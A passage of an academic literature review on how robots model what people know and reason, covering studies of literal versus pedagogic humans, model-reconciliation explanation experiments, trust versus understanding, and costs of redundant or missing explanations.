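In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two mistakes a robot can make about whether a person is trying to teach it. A literal person does what earns the most reward, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that also show the robot what they want. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

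In their illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero. If the person was actually literal, the pedagogic robot has ruled out grass even though it may be allowed. A literal robot that watches a pedagogic person learns less than it could, but it does not rule out the truth.

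Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let $u$ be a payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. Its first subscript describes the person and its second the robot, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$u_{PP} \ge u_{PL} \ge u_{LL} \ge u_{LP}$$

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person, and the last because the literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person. The middle step only requires that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does no worse than one who doesn't try, so the ranking can hold even when people are quite irrational. The ranking puts a pedagogic robot with a literal person last, so it is safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is literal than to wrongly assume that they are pedagogic.

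They tested this on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group, the teachers, knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that the learner's later points would count towards their own bonus. The teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one.

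As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Unexpectedly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers evidently deviated from that model.

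Milli and Dragan's explanation is that some of the people asked to teach were being literal. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for almost 90 percent of those who weren't asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group of teachers with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. They got the same drop when each simulated person could switch between the two styles from one action to the next, in proportions fitted to the individual participants.

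But they acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. At 90 percent, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

Giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict better and infer worse. A person has one of two goals and can take one of three actions:

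| | Goal 1: first, second, third action | Goal 2: first, second, third action |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2, 1, 0 times | 0, 2, 4 times |
| Model 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as model 2 does, because it is right that people with goal 2 favour the third action. But the third action gives that goal away under either model. Only the second action is ambiguous, and there model 1 is no better than a coin toss, while model 2 correctly leans towards goal 2. If we start with both goals equally likely, model 1 gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 1/8, and model 2 gives them 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many for model 2.)

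### What carries over to explanation

These theorems about inferred rewards and teaching apply to explanation only by analogy. The robots in them learn from people, whereas an explaining robot predicts what a person will conclude. Many of the negative results depend on inferring a reward from behaviour, which is ambiguous because several rewards can produce the same behaviour. A robot that adds a fact to its estimate and computes the best plan does not have that problem. The theorems still suggest that the kind of error can matter more than its size, as it did for Fetch, and that a human model that is right more often may still be worse for explanation.

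These theorems come closer to applying when the robot has to learn its assumed human model from what people do. If it infers a commander's beliefs from the routes they choose, several sets of beliefs may fit equally well, and a wrong assumption about how commanders choose could make it pick the wrong set. The theorems would still need new proofs, because the robot would be inferring beliefs rather than rewards.

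Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds if the two sides swap roles, because the proof uses only the order of the responses. The worst case would then be a person who looks for messages in the behaviour of a robot that is simply being efficient. But this version requires the person to draw the best possible conclusions, which is a much stronger assumption about a commander than about a computer.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no sensitivity analysis of explicable planning or model reconciliation. The search did not cover formal work on teaching with a wrong model of the learner, which may contain relevant results. The field's guarantees tend not to address errors in the human model. For example, *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) states that its planner finds the smallest possible explanation, but assumes in a footnote that the robot knows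 the person's model.

The nearest case in which the robot does the communicating is a simulation in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019). The robot assumes that the person learns from what they see, so it sometimes acts to influence what they believe about it. When the simulated person did not learn, this robot could do worse than robots with other strategies. It lost less if it assumed that people learn fast, because it then took fewer such actions. The paper therefore recommends that an unsure robot start by communicating less. The opposite suits a robot that uses MMEs, because an unnecessary fact only takes a moment, whereas the robot in the paper's experiment with people communicated by deliberately unbalancing a pendulum that both were trying to keep upright.

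## User studies in which the robot had the person's map

In the examples so far, the commander notices at once when the robot's route is not the best one on the map, but real people may not. Chakraborti and colleagues knew of no earlier tests of model reconciliation on people when they ran their own. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, a 2018 preprint published at a conference in 2019, contains two experiments set in the damaged building. In the first, people took the robot's place and explained its plans. In the second, they took the commander's place and judged them. The two sides' models differed only in the map, and the explainer knew the other side's map.

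### People in the robot's place

Participants in the first experiment saw two maps side by side. The left one showed the building as it really was, with the robot's plan drawn in. The right one was a teammate's map, which had some of the rubble in the wrong places. Participants had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by marking changes on the teammate's map. Each participant explained 12 plans. Chakraborti and colleagues recruited students through a departmental email, paid them $10 each and dropped five who had misread the instructions, which left 22. Twelve of these could give as much information as they liked, and the other ten had to give as little as they thought necessary.

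The researchers then compared each explanation with those their algorithms would produce. Without a limit, people mostly gave full-difference explanations. When asked to be brief, they mostly gave MCEs. Few in either group gave a plan patch explanation, which corrects only facts about the actions in the plan and so shows that the plan works but not that it is the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being asked, but reported that this was wrong. They suggest that people included these details because the maps differed little and nobody was in a hurry.

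The switch to MCEs shows that people can find one on a small map, but not that they would choose to, because the instruction to make the plan optimal with as little information as possible nearly defines an MCE. The unrestricted group is more relevant to a robot with a poor estimate, because a full-difference explanation also works for listeners who know more than the explainer assumes. But these participants could see exactly what the teammate lacked, so they didn't need that protection. They may have given every difference because it was easier. Copying differences takes no planning, whereas an MCE requires the explainer to work out which ones matter.

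Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the map updates had been necessary and sufficient. Both groups were more confident that the updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, although the researchers had primed them by asking for map updates. The group that had to be brief was less confident overall. The paper's summary table nevertheless lists participants as largely agreeing on both points. Some participants added written comments comparing the plan's cost with that of other routes, or ruling out a particular route the teammate might have in mind. They were doing part of the planning for the listener, who has to do all of it under model reconciliation.

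### People in the commander's place

In their second experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues used the same 12 maps in a game with 27 people. Players saw a plan drawn on a map that they knew might differ from the robot's, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They could first buy an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, and they could pass if they were still unsure.

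Players earned 50 points for a right verdict and lost 20 for a wrong one, 5 for an explanation, and none for passing. The researchers also told players they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, although the game contained no such plan. Players got $10 for taking part and a bonus of up to $10, paid in full for 540 points or more.

On six of the maps, every player got the robot's optimal plan. On the other six, some players got an explicable plan or a compromise instead. A player who asked about an optimal plan received, at random, an MCE, a full-difference explanation or a plan patch explanation. A player who asked about an explicable plan lost 5 points and received an empty explanation, because the robot had nothing to correct in their map.

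Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They recognised that it was optimal after an MCE or a full-difference explanation, and they could generally tell whether a plan patch explanation had settled the question of optimality.

People could have done well on this test without using the explanations. When the robot presented its optimal plan, "optimal" was the correct answer after every MCE and every full-difference explanation. It was wrong only after a plan patch explanation on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers). If people asked equally often about every map, someone who always answered "optimal" would have been right at least six times in seven. The best evidence that people used the explanations is that they also did well on those few maps.

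The accuracy results also exclude everyone who did not ask for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) explain that these people may have been using a model other than the map on the screen, which would violate the assumptions of model reconciliation. Excluding them makes sense for testing explanations under the theory's own conditions, but it removes the cases in which the robot's estimate was most likely to be wrong and leaves no comparison group to show how much the explanations helped.

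### When people asked and when they did not

According to the theory, a person asks for an explanation exactly when the plan is not optimal in their model. The players did something else:

| The plan on the player's map | What the theory predicts | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Nobody asks | Asked about a third of the time |
| Not optimal | Everybody asks | Did not ask about 40 percent of the time |

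The robot had the right map in both cases, so factual errors in its estimate can't explain the results. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that the problem was the assumption that people plan perfectly. Someone who cannot tell that a plan is optimal may ask about it needlessly, and someone who overlooks a shorter route has no reason to ask. They also suggest that the scoring made players cautious, as another possible cause of the needless requests. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2019 paper on learning explanations from data similarly lists limited powers of inference as a source of confusion separate from missing or mistaken facts.

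The scoring is enough to explain those requests. A right verdict was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 5 points for an explanation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. If an explanation was sure to settle the matter, anyone less than 93 percent confident should have requested one. With the threatened 400-point penalty, a request was worthwhile if there was even a one-in-80 chance that the plan could not work and the explanation would reveal it.

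Under the bonus scheme, explanations cost players almost no money. A player who spent points on an explanation for each of the 12 maps and judged every plan correctly scored 540 and got the full $10. A player who never requested an explanation and made a single mistake scored 530 and got $7. Players could therefore have good reason to ask often without being unusually cautious.

Players also knew that their map might be wrong, so even a player who planned perfectly had reason to ask about a plan that looked optimal on that map. The explicable plans were in fact far from the robot's best plans. The needless requests are therefore weak evidence that people plan badly.

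The missing requests are stronger evidence, because caution cannot explain them. Every incentive in the game encouraged people to ask for explanations, yet they requested none for 40 percent of the plans that should have puzzled them. Growing trust in the robot does not seem to be the reason either, since Chakraborti and colleagues found no decline in requests over the course of the game.

Most likely, many players did not see the better route on their own map. Some may have seen it but marked the plan as merely workable without asking, since the game offered that answer. Others may have reasoned that a robot whose route runs through a wall on an old map probably knows that the wall is gone. The papers do not report the verdicts of the people who did not ask, which would help to separate these possibilities. In all three cases, the robot's estimate included the right map but was still misspecified,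 because it was wrong about how the person would reason from that map.

These rates also show that a robot can learn little by waiting for questions. If half of its plans look suboptimal to the commander, a request raises the probability that the current plan is one of them from 50 to 64 percent, and silence lowers it only to 38 percent. This gives little support to the proposal that a robot should detect a wrong estimate from the person's dissatisfaction.

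A robot might do better if it knew the individual. In the preprint, Chakraborti and colleagues report that players seemed to fall into two groups, one strongly inclined to ask about inexplicable plans and one not. If someone in the second group asked nothing, that would be very weak evidence that they found the plan explicable.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The figure of one third comes from only 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 48 percent, and the range is wider if several cases came from the same player. The preprint also lists 382 cases that needed an explanation, 25 with a compromise plan and 40 with an explicable plan, for a total of 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324.

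### People who had the facts and still went wrong

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people can reason correctly about a plan when they have all the facts. The study gave 20 people four planning tasks, each with a full written description, pictures and an optimal plan. It then added a restriction that made the plan worse or the task impossible, and asked participants to explain why the restriction had that effect. For example, a satellite has two instruments for photographing stars and planets, and participants had to say why the job takes longer if the satellite uses the first instrument for a particular picture.

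To check an answer, the researchers removed the feature that the participant had blamed and solved the task again with and without the restriction. If the two plans then cost the same, the participant had found a full cause. The 160 answers contained 265 reasons:

| Effect of removing the reason | Number of reasons |
|---|---|
| The whole difference disappears | 159 |
| Part of the difference disappears | 58 |
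| The difference stays the same | 48 |

The 48 irrelevant reasons, 18 percent of the total, are the clearest sign that participants planned imperfectly. In the satellite task, several people blamed the time it takes to switch on and calibrate the second instrument, although the satellite can do this during other tasks. Every participant had the information needed to see that. The 58 partial reasons are harder to interpret because Krarup and colleagues tested each reason separately, so someone who gave two partial reasons may have given a complete answer.

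*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand model reconciliation better from pictures than from text. The system displays the person's own plan, highlights the steps that fail and shows where everything is after each step. To control what participants believed, the researchers taught them a delivery task with a deliberate error, either in the rules for an action or in the starting situation. Participants first made a plan that worked in this faulty version of the task. They then learned that the version they had been taught contained an error, received an explanation as pictures or as text, answered seven questions about it and tried to correct their plan.

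The researchers analysed data from 170 of the 200 people they recruited. Those who saw the pictures answered 5.4 questions correctly on average, against 4.8 for those who read the text. The picture group also corrected their plans more often, 70 percent of the time against 63, but this difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.30$). The gap was wider among people with a computer science background, at 80 percent against 59.

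In terms of model reconciliation, the explanation succeeded for everyone, because it supplied the facts that separated their model from the robot's. Yet 30 percent of those who saw the pictures and 37 percent of those who read the text could not then produce a plan that worked. Making a plan is harder than recognising that someone else's is good, and some of the failures may have been slips, but an updated model was not enough for many people. The display may have helped by showing which steps failed, which left people less to work out for themselves. The explainers in the rescue experiment gave similar help when they added cost comparisons.

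### Trust is a poor measure of understanding

At the end of the rescue game, most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. They had good reason to trust it, since every plan worked and every explanation was true. But a player who had merely got used to agreeing would have come to trust the robot too, even without understanding its plans. To find out whether trust depends on understanding, researchers have to include choices that people ought to reject.

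In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) asked 120 people to choose routes for robots in six scenarios. The robot always recommended a route that passed advertisements, which the participant then had to sit through. Participants earned a fixed sum, so the advertisements lowered their hourly pay. Every scenario also offered a route without advertisements, and three offered a third route that the robot could not complete, for example because the robot was too wide for a gap.

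One group got no explanations. Another got a model-reconciliation explanation, for example that the robot was too wide to fit through the gap. The last group got this and was also told the designer's motives: the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements and had placed boxes to narrow the other passage.

| | No explanation | Robot's limits explained | Limits and designer's motives explained |
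|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Chose the impossible route, where there was one | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Chose the route without advertisements, where there were two routes | In between | 55.8% | 18.3% |

Explaining the robot's limits nearly halved the number of impossible choices but barely changed trust. The group that also learned the designer's motives trusted the robot most but was the least likely to choose the route that saved them time. A researcher with only the trust scores would have concluded that this group got the best explanations. The two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied, so satisfaction scores would not have corrected that mistake.

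Participants' comments show that many of them knew exactly what the designer wanted, and some thought it was their job to help, so the low figure of 18.3 percent does not mean that people misunderstood the designer. Caglar and colleagues believe that a few extra seconds of advertising were not enough to put people off. The impossible routes are a better measure of understanding, since nobody had a reason to choose one knowingly.

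Another experiment offers weaker evidence of the same separation between accuracy and trust. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans from a language model, half of which were wrong by design. People judged an average of 1.76 out of two plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without, while their trust did not change significantly. But the explanation stated whether the plan was correct, and people read it before giving their verdict, whereas without explanations they had to judge before being given an answer. The improvement may therefore show only that people repeated what they were told, although they still misjudged about one plan in eight.

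When participants could instead ask the language model to revise part of its plan, their trust tended to rise and their accuracy tended to fall, though neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have judged revised plans less critically because they assumed the planner had corrected itself.

### Explanations that are equal only in theory

A search for the shortest explanation counts every fact equally. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, however, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions to others that the theory treats as equivalent.

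A preference like this could settle ties that the published search breaks at random. For example, when Fetch had no information about what its listener knew, it could choose between the tucking rule and the crouching side effect. The result suggests that people would rather hear about the side effect.

But a robot can safely use this preference only to choose between explanations that are otherwise equally good. Someone who knows none of Fetch's three facts needs to be told the tucking rule, and a robot that overestimated what they knew could leave it out in favor of the kind of fact people like.

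People's preferences also vary with the situation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares full explanations with contrastive ones, which explain only why a system did one thing rather than another. (A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) People significantly preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in another two. In a fifth, the preference for the contrastive explanation was not significant, and in the sixth, people split into two camps. Overall, people did not rate contrastive explanations as better.

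### The condition that nobody ran

In every condition of the rescue experiments, the robot had an accurate map of what the person believed. So no player paid for an explanation and then received a correction that was already on their map, and no player had a false belief about the route that the robot did not know about. The full-difference explanations included facts that were irrelevant to the plan, but none of those facts were already on the player's map.

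The researchers deliberately left out conformant explanations and the other methods for uncertain estimates. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues argued that the experiments remain valid because later work relaxes the assumption of a known model "without affecting the output of model reconciliation". In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues justified the omission by saying that such methods differ from the basic ones only in the estimate.

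That is true of the form of the output, which is still a set of facts that makes the plan optimal in some model. But people experience it differently, because they may be told facts they already know or have to answer questions first. The rescue experiments cannot show how people react to either, or what happens when a person's real model is outside the set the robot considered.

The studies also tend to exclude people whose beliefs differ from the robot's estimate. The accuracy figures from the rescue game cover only players who asked for an explanation. Kumar and colleagues dropped participants who could not make a working plan in the faulty task, because the algorithm needs the user's model as input. Dropping them is a sound way to compare pictures with text, but a robot outside the laboratory cannot exclude a commander who has misunderstood the briefing. Some of the remaining participants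 may not have believed what the researchers had taught them, since they could test their first plan as they built it and may have reached a working one by trial and error.

The rescue game would need only small changes to test the effect of a wrong estimate. The researchers could mark one of the robot's corrections on the player's map beforehand without updating the robot's estimate, so that the player would pay for a redundant explanation. Or they could draw rubble across the robot's real route on the player's map and leave it out of the estimate. The robot's explanation would then be true, but its plan would still appear to the player to run into a blocked corridor.

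## Experiments with explanations that did not fit what the listener knew

Psychologists have tested something close to the missing condition, with people as the explainers. In *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007) gave computer experts information about a layperson's knowledge before the two talked. For some of the experts, this information was false.

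### Experts with the wrong picture of a layperson

Forty-five computer science students served as experts, and each advised one layperson, a student of psychology or the humanities. The laypeople all had a moderate knowledge of computing, having correctly answered 5 to 8 of 12 questions on each of two tests, one about computers and one about the internet. The expert saw the layperson's level in both subjects on six-point scales at the top of the screen. One group of experts saw the true levels, another saw levels two points too high, and the rest saw levels two points too low. The laypeople did not know that the experts could see any information about them.

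The two members of each pair sat in separate rooms and typed to each other. The layperson sent six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is or why a printer prints only one frame of a web page, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. The conversation took about an hour and a half. The laypeople wrote their own answers to the six questions before and after it. They could score up to 18 points, and averaged less than one before the conversation.

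These are the averages per pair, with the statements added up over the three kinds that the researchers counted:

| | Accurate information | Level shown too high | Level shown too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic statements by the expert | 34.5 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Advanced statements by the expert | 23.9 | 32.6 | 11.7 |
| Points the layperson gained | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Follow-up questions | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
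| – about something the expert had said | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| – asking for further information | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A basic statement, such as "web pages are written in HTML", requires little or no knowledge of computing. The experts evidently believed the scales, since those who thought they were addressing a beginner made half as many advanced statements as those with accurate information.

The laypeople learned about a quarter less when there was an error in either direction. Wittwer and colleagues compared the accurate group with the other two combined and found a significant difference ($p = 0.03$). It accounted for about a tenth of the variation in learning.

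The researchers conclude that underestimating a learner is as harmful as overestimating one, but they did not test the two errors against each other. With 15 pairs in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends about two points in either direction, which is roughly the size of the whole loss from a wrong estimate. Based on the published figures, neither error would quite have reached significance if compared separately with the accurate group. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that a wrong estimate does harm, but very little evidence about which error is worse.

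Laypeople whose experts overestimated their knowledge asked far more about words and statements they hadn't understood ($p = 0.003$), while those whose experts underestimated it tended to ask for more information, though the difference was weaker ($p = 0.08$). But even the most inquisitive group asked fewer than four questions about six explanations and still learned less.

Wittwer and colleagues suggest that people hold back questions because they must first notice the problem, put it into words and decide that asking is worth the effort, and typing adds to that effort. The silent players in the rescue-map study may have stopped at any of these steps. The questions people did ask had no visible effect on the experts, whose explanations were as technical at the end of the conversation as at the beginning.

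### From a human expert to a robot

This experiment comes the closest of the available experiments to testing a wrong assumed human model, because the researchers changed only the explainer's estimate of what the listener knew. The laypeople in all three groups knew about the same amount, and the experts could say whatever they liked, so any systematic difference in learning came from the false levels on the screen. The experts kept working from the levels they had seen, like a robot that checks its explanation only against its own estimate.

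There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to a robot. The most important is that explanations were about the same length in every group, averaging 110 to 113 words, and contained nearly the same total number of statements. When an expert underestimated a layperson, basic statements therefore replaced advanced ones, so the layperson got needless basics and too few of the advanced statements they needed.

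A robot that underestimates what someone knows can make the same mistake if it uses MCEs, as Fetch did with the listener who knew the crouching rule, or if it has a strict limit on how much it may say. If it uses MMEs or full-difference explanations, the underestimate only makes it include unnecessary facts.

It isn't clear that the basic statements were redundant. The laypeople scored less than one point out of 18 beforehand, so they can't have known much about FTP servers or the other topics. Wittwer and colleagues think the simple explanations overlapped too much with what people knew about computers in general. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that these explanations left out some of the ideas that earned points on the test, whose model answers the researchers wrote with the help of a computer expert.

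These errors also differ in kind from a robot's. Each expert pitched the whole explanation to two numbers, whereas a robot can overestimate what someone knows about one fact and underestimate what they know about another. The researchers didn't give anyone a false belief that the expert was unaware of. A layperson who misses a quarter of a lesson has still learned most of it, but a commander who lacks one fact about a passage may think the robot's whole plan is impossible.

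Two experiments from 2006 came closer to testing the effect of adding words without taking any away. A robot chef named cooking tools to novices and experts, either with or without a description of each tool. The descriptions improved the exchange of information with novices and made no measurable difference with experts. The second experiment, which rewarded people for speed and accuracy, gave the same result. Experienced cooks could still feel patronised by a robot that describes a whisk, even if they pick the right tool every time.

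### Wrong about how people draw conclusions

A robot can also know what someone believes and be wrong about how they reason. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a simulated self-driving car that taught people its driving style by example. A list of weights $\theta$ set how much each of five factors mattered to the car's driving, including its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. The true weights, $\theta^*$, put fairly little emphasis on keeping away from other cars. Someone who understood this trade-off could predict what the car would do in traffic they had not seen it handle.

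The car chose its examples by predicting what a person would conclude from them. If the person sees drives $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the car assumes that they update their belief about the weights by

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

and it looks for the traffic situations that make the true weights most probable. The assumption about human reasoning sits in the last term, $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$, which says how well a drive fits a given list of weights in the person's eyes.

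An exact reasoner rules out every list of weights for which the drive would not have been optimal. The approximate models allow for people who cannot see such fine differences. In one version, the person considers a list of weights possible as long as its best drive lies within some distance of the drive they saw. In the other, the person rules nothing out, but finds a list of weights less likely the further away its best drive is. Huang and colleagues measured this distance in three ways: by how well the two drives score on the weights, by how far apart the cars are on the road, and by whether the cars follow the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. This gave five approximate models, because the two versions are identical when only strategy counts.

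For an exact reasoner, the car picked a single example, which was enough to identify the right list of weights because every other list would have produced a slightly different drive in that situation. It showed more examples when it used the approximate models.

The researchers then showed the examples to 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen under one of the six assumptions. They then picked which of four drives was the car's in each of six new situations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Higher confidence raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong.

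People taught with one of the five approximate models scored higher than those taught as exact reasoners ($p = 0.025$). This model measured distance on the road and ruled out whatever was too far off. The other four did little or no better than the exact model. The evidence for the best model is weak because Huang and colleagues picked it after seeing the scores, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a $p$-value below 0.01. Still, their explanation makes sense, since people see where a car goes but do not work out its score. People also notice whether the car merges with plenty of room or almost scrapes the other car, which the strategy measure ignores.

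The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with their scores ($r = 0.03$). The researchers also gave another 28 people examples from eight randomly chosen situations. Examples chosen by the best model did not lead to significantly higher scores than these random ones ($p = 0.23$), and those chosen by the exact model seemed to lead to lower scores. A robot that chooses examples on the assumption that people reason perfectly may therefore teach them less than one that chooses examples at random.

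People who had only seen examples of the car merging in front of others did worse on a test where it would merge behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The examples were true, but people apparently took them as a rule. The crouching rule can similarly spoil a listener's existing understanding of Fetch's plan.

Huang and colleagues then made sure that people saw both strategies in each kind of situation. They tested this on 53 new participants, split over two conditions, with modest results. Examples chosen by the best model now beat the random examples ($p = 0.049$), but random examples with both strategies included did not ($p = 0.159$). The paper reports $p = 0.07$ for the overall benefit of showing both strategies, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.18, so the benefit is less certain than the paper suggests.

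Before the study with people, the researchers tested every set of examples on simulated learners whose reasoning matched one of the models exactly. All the sets, including the random one, taught the exact reasoner equally well. Each approximate reasoner learned most from the examples chosen for it and very little from the random set. Mistaking an exact reasoner for an approximate one therefore only meant that the learner had to watch a few more drives. This is consistent with the formal asymmetry for MMEs, where it is safer to underestimate the listener than to overestimate them.

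Real people were harder to teach than any of these learners. In the journal version of the study, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that their candidate models do not fully capture how people extrapolate, and propose a stronger one.

### A long explanation is not always a redundant one

Arguments against redundancy often assume that people can only take in so much. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, expected to see this limit when they gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender. The recommender found listeners with similar taste, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a small flow chart of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the system had picked it.

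The researchers varied how truthful the explanations were and how much of the system they covered. The fullest version described the real method and all its stages. A middle version replaced the 100 trees with a single tree that roughly imitated them and left out some of the rest. Two other versions were each strong on one of these qualities and weak on the other. The researchers scored participants' understanding from 0 to 10, based on their correct statements about the system minus their incorrect ones.

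Three of the four best scores came from people given the fullest version, and most people given the middle version scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the middle one to strike the right balance. People whose explanations covered more of the system also thought reading them was more worth the effort. Each group had only four or five people, so these patterns are suggestive at most.

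The results count against the idea that a short explanation is always better for the listener. But they don't show that redundancy is harmless, because very little in these explanations was redundant. None of the participants had a background in computer science, so the workings of 100 decision trees were new to all of them. The experiment varied what the explanation contained but not what the listeners knew.

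It is also only weak evidence of overload. The two groups that got truthful detail about the trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. They also looked at the overview of the whole system about half as often as the group given a very simple account of the trees, and the researchers suspect that the detail had used up their attention. However, half of the people in those two groups never received the overview, which could explain the whole difference.

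Every participant had a complete list of the features the recommender used, but all of them at some point thought it had information that it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times, asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics, read the list again and decided that it probably didn't. Unlike a planning model, listeners do not reliably treat whatever a list leaves out as false. A robot that has told someone everything it does therefore can't assume that they have dropped their wrong ideas about what else it does.

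### When people want a household robot to explain itself

The results are different when people judge an explanation of a single action. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 volunteers from universities about a robot that cleans a kitchen. In one scenario, the user asks it to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table, but it goes and opens the dishwasher first, because it can't do that with its hands full. Participants read between three and six such scenarios, said how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation, and rated six possible ones for usefulness:

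| What the explanation contained | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key reason | 4.38 |
| The key reason and a further, redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Surprise strongly predicted whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds by 3.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 5.6. That interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from 33 people. If the regression used the scale as printed, someone who was not surprised at all would still want an explanation about 42 percent of the time. That is slightly more often than players in the rescue game asked about optimal plans.

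These ratings favour brevity, whereas Kulesza and colleagues found that fuller explanations did better. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because how much explanation helps depends on what the person wants to know. An account of every part is useful to someone trying to understand a whole recommender, but someone who wonders why the robot walked past the cups needs only one reason and would find more detail distracting. A robot explaining a plan is closer to the second case, at least while the person is busy, although a new operator who will be steering the robot for months might want a fuller account.

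The two lowest-rated explanations told users only what they already knew. One said that the robot was opening the dishwasher, which the user could see, and the other stated the robot's goal, which the user had given it. Each is both a redundant explanation and a missed explanation, because it also omits the reason for the action. The low ratings presumably reflect the missing reason much more than the repetition, since people gave a 4.06 to an explanation that included the reason and a superfluous action.

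Wang and colleagues built a simple assumed human model on these results. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it. The robot can keep a separate list for each user. If the lists start out empty, it explains every new step once, so it tends to give redundant explanations at first. After one explanation, it counts the step as expected, even if the user was on the phone at the time or did not understand the explanation.

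### What each error costs

Wang and colleagues' ratings allow a rough comparison of the two errors on a single scale. Adding a redundant action to a good explanation lowered the rating by 0.32 points, while leaving out the reason lowered it by about 2.8, nearly nine times as much. Under the rule for adding an extra fact to a conformant explanation, a robot with these penalties should state the fact whenever there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that the person needs it.

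The learning scores of Wittwer and colleagues give a ratio close to one, so the robot should state the fact only if the person is at least about as likely as not to need it. Whether the robot should speak can therefore depend on which measure it uses. If one person in five holds a false belief, correcting it requires a ratio of at least four to one, which the kitchen ratings easily exceed and the learning scores fall well short of.

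The kitchen ratings are the better guide for a robot that can add a sentence without dropping another, because they are the only figures here that come from adding one superfluous item to an otherwise good explanation. The robot chef results are consistent with them, since experts lost nothing by hearing descriptions they didn't need. The equal losses in the expert study came from explanations of fixed length, in which too much basic information left too little room for the rest. Designers who tightly limit what a robot may say risk similar losses.

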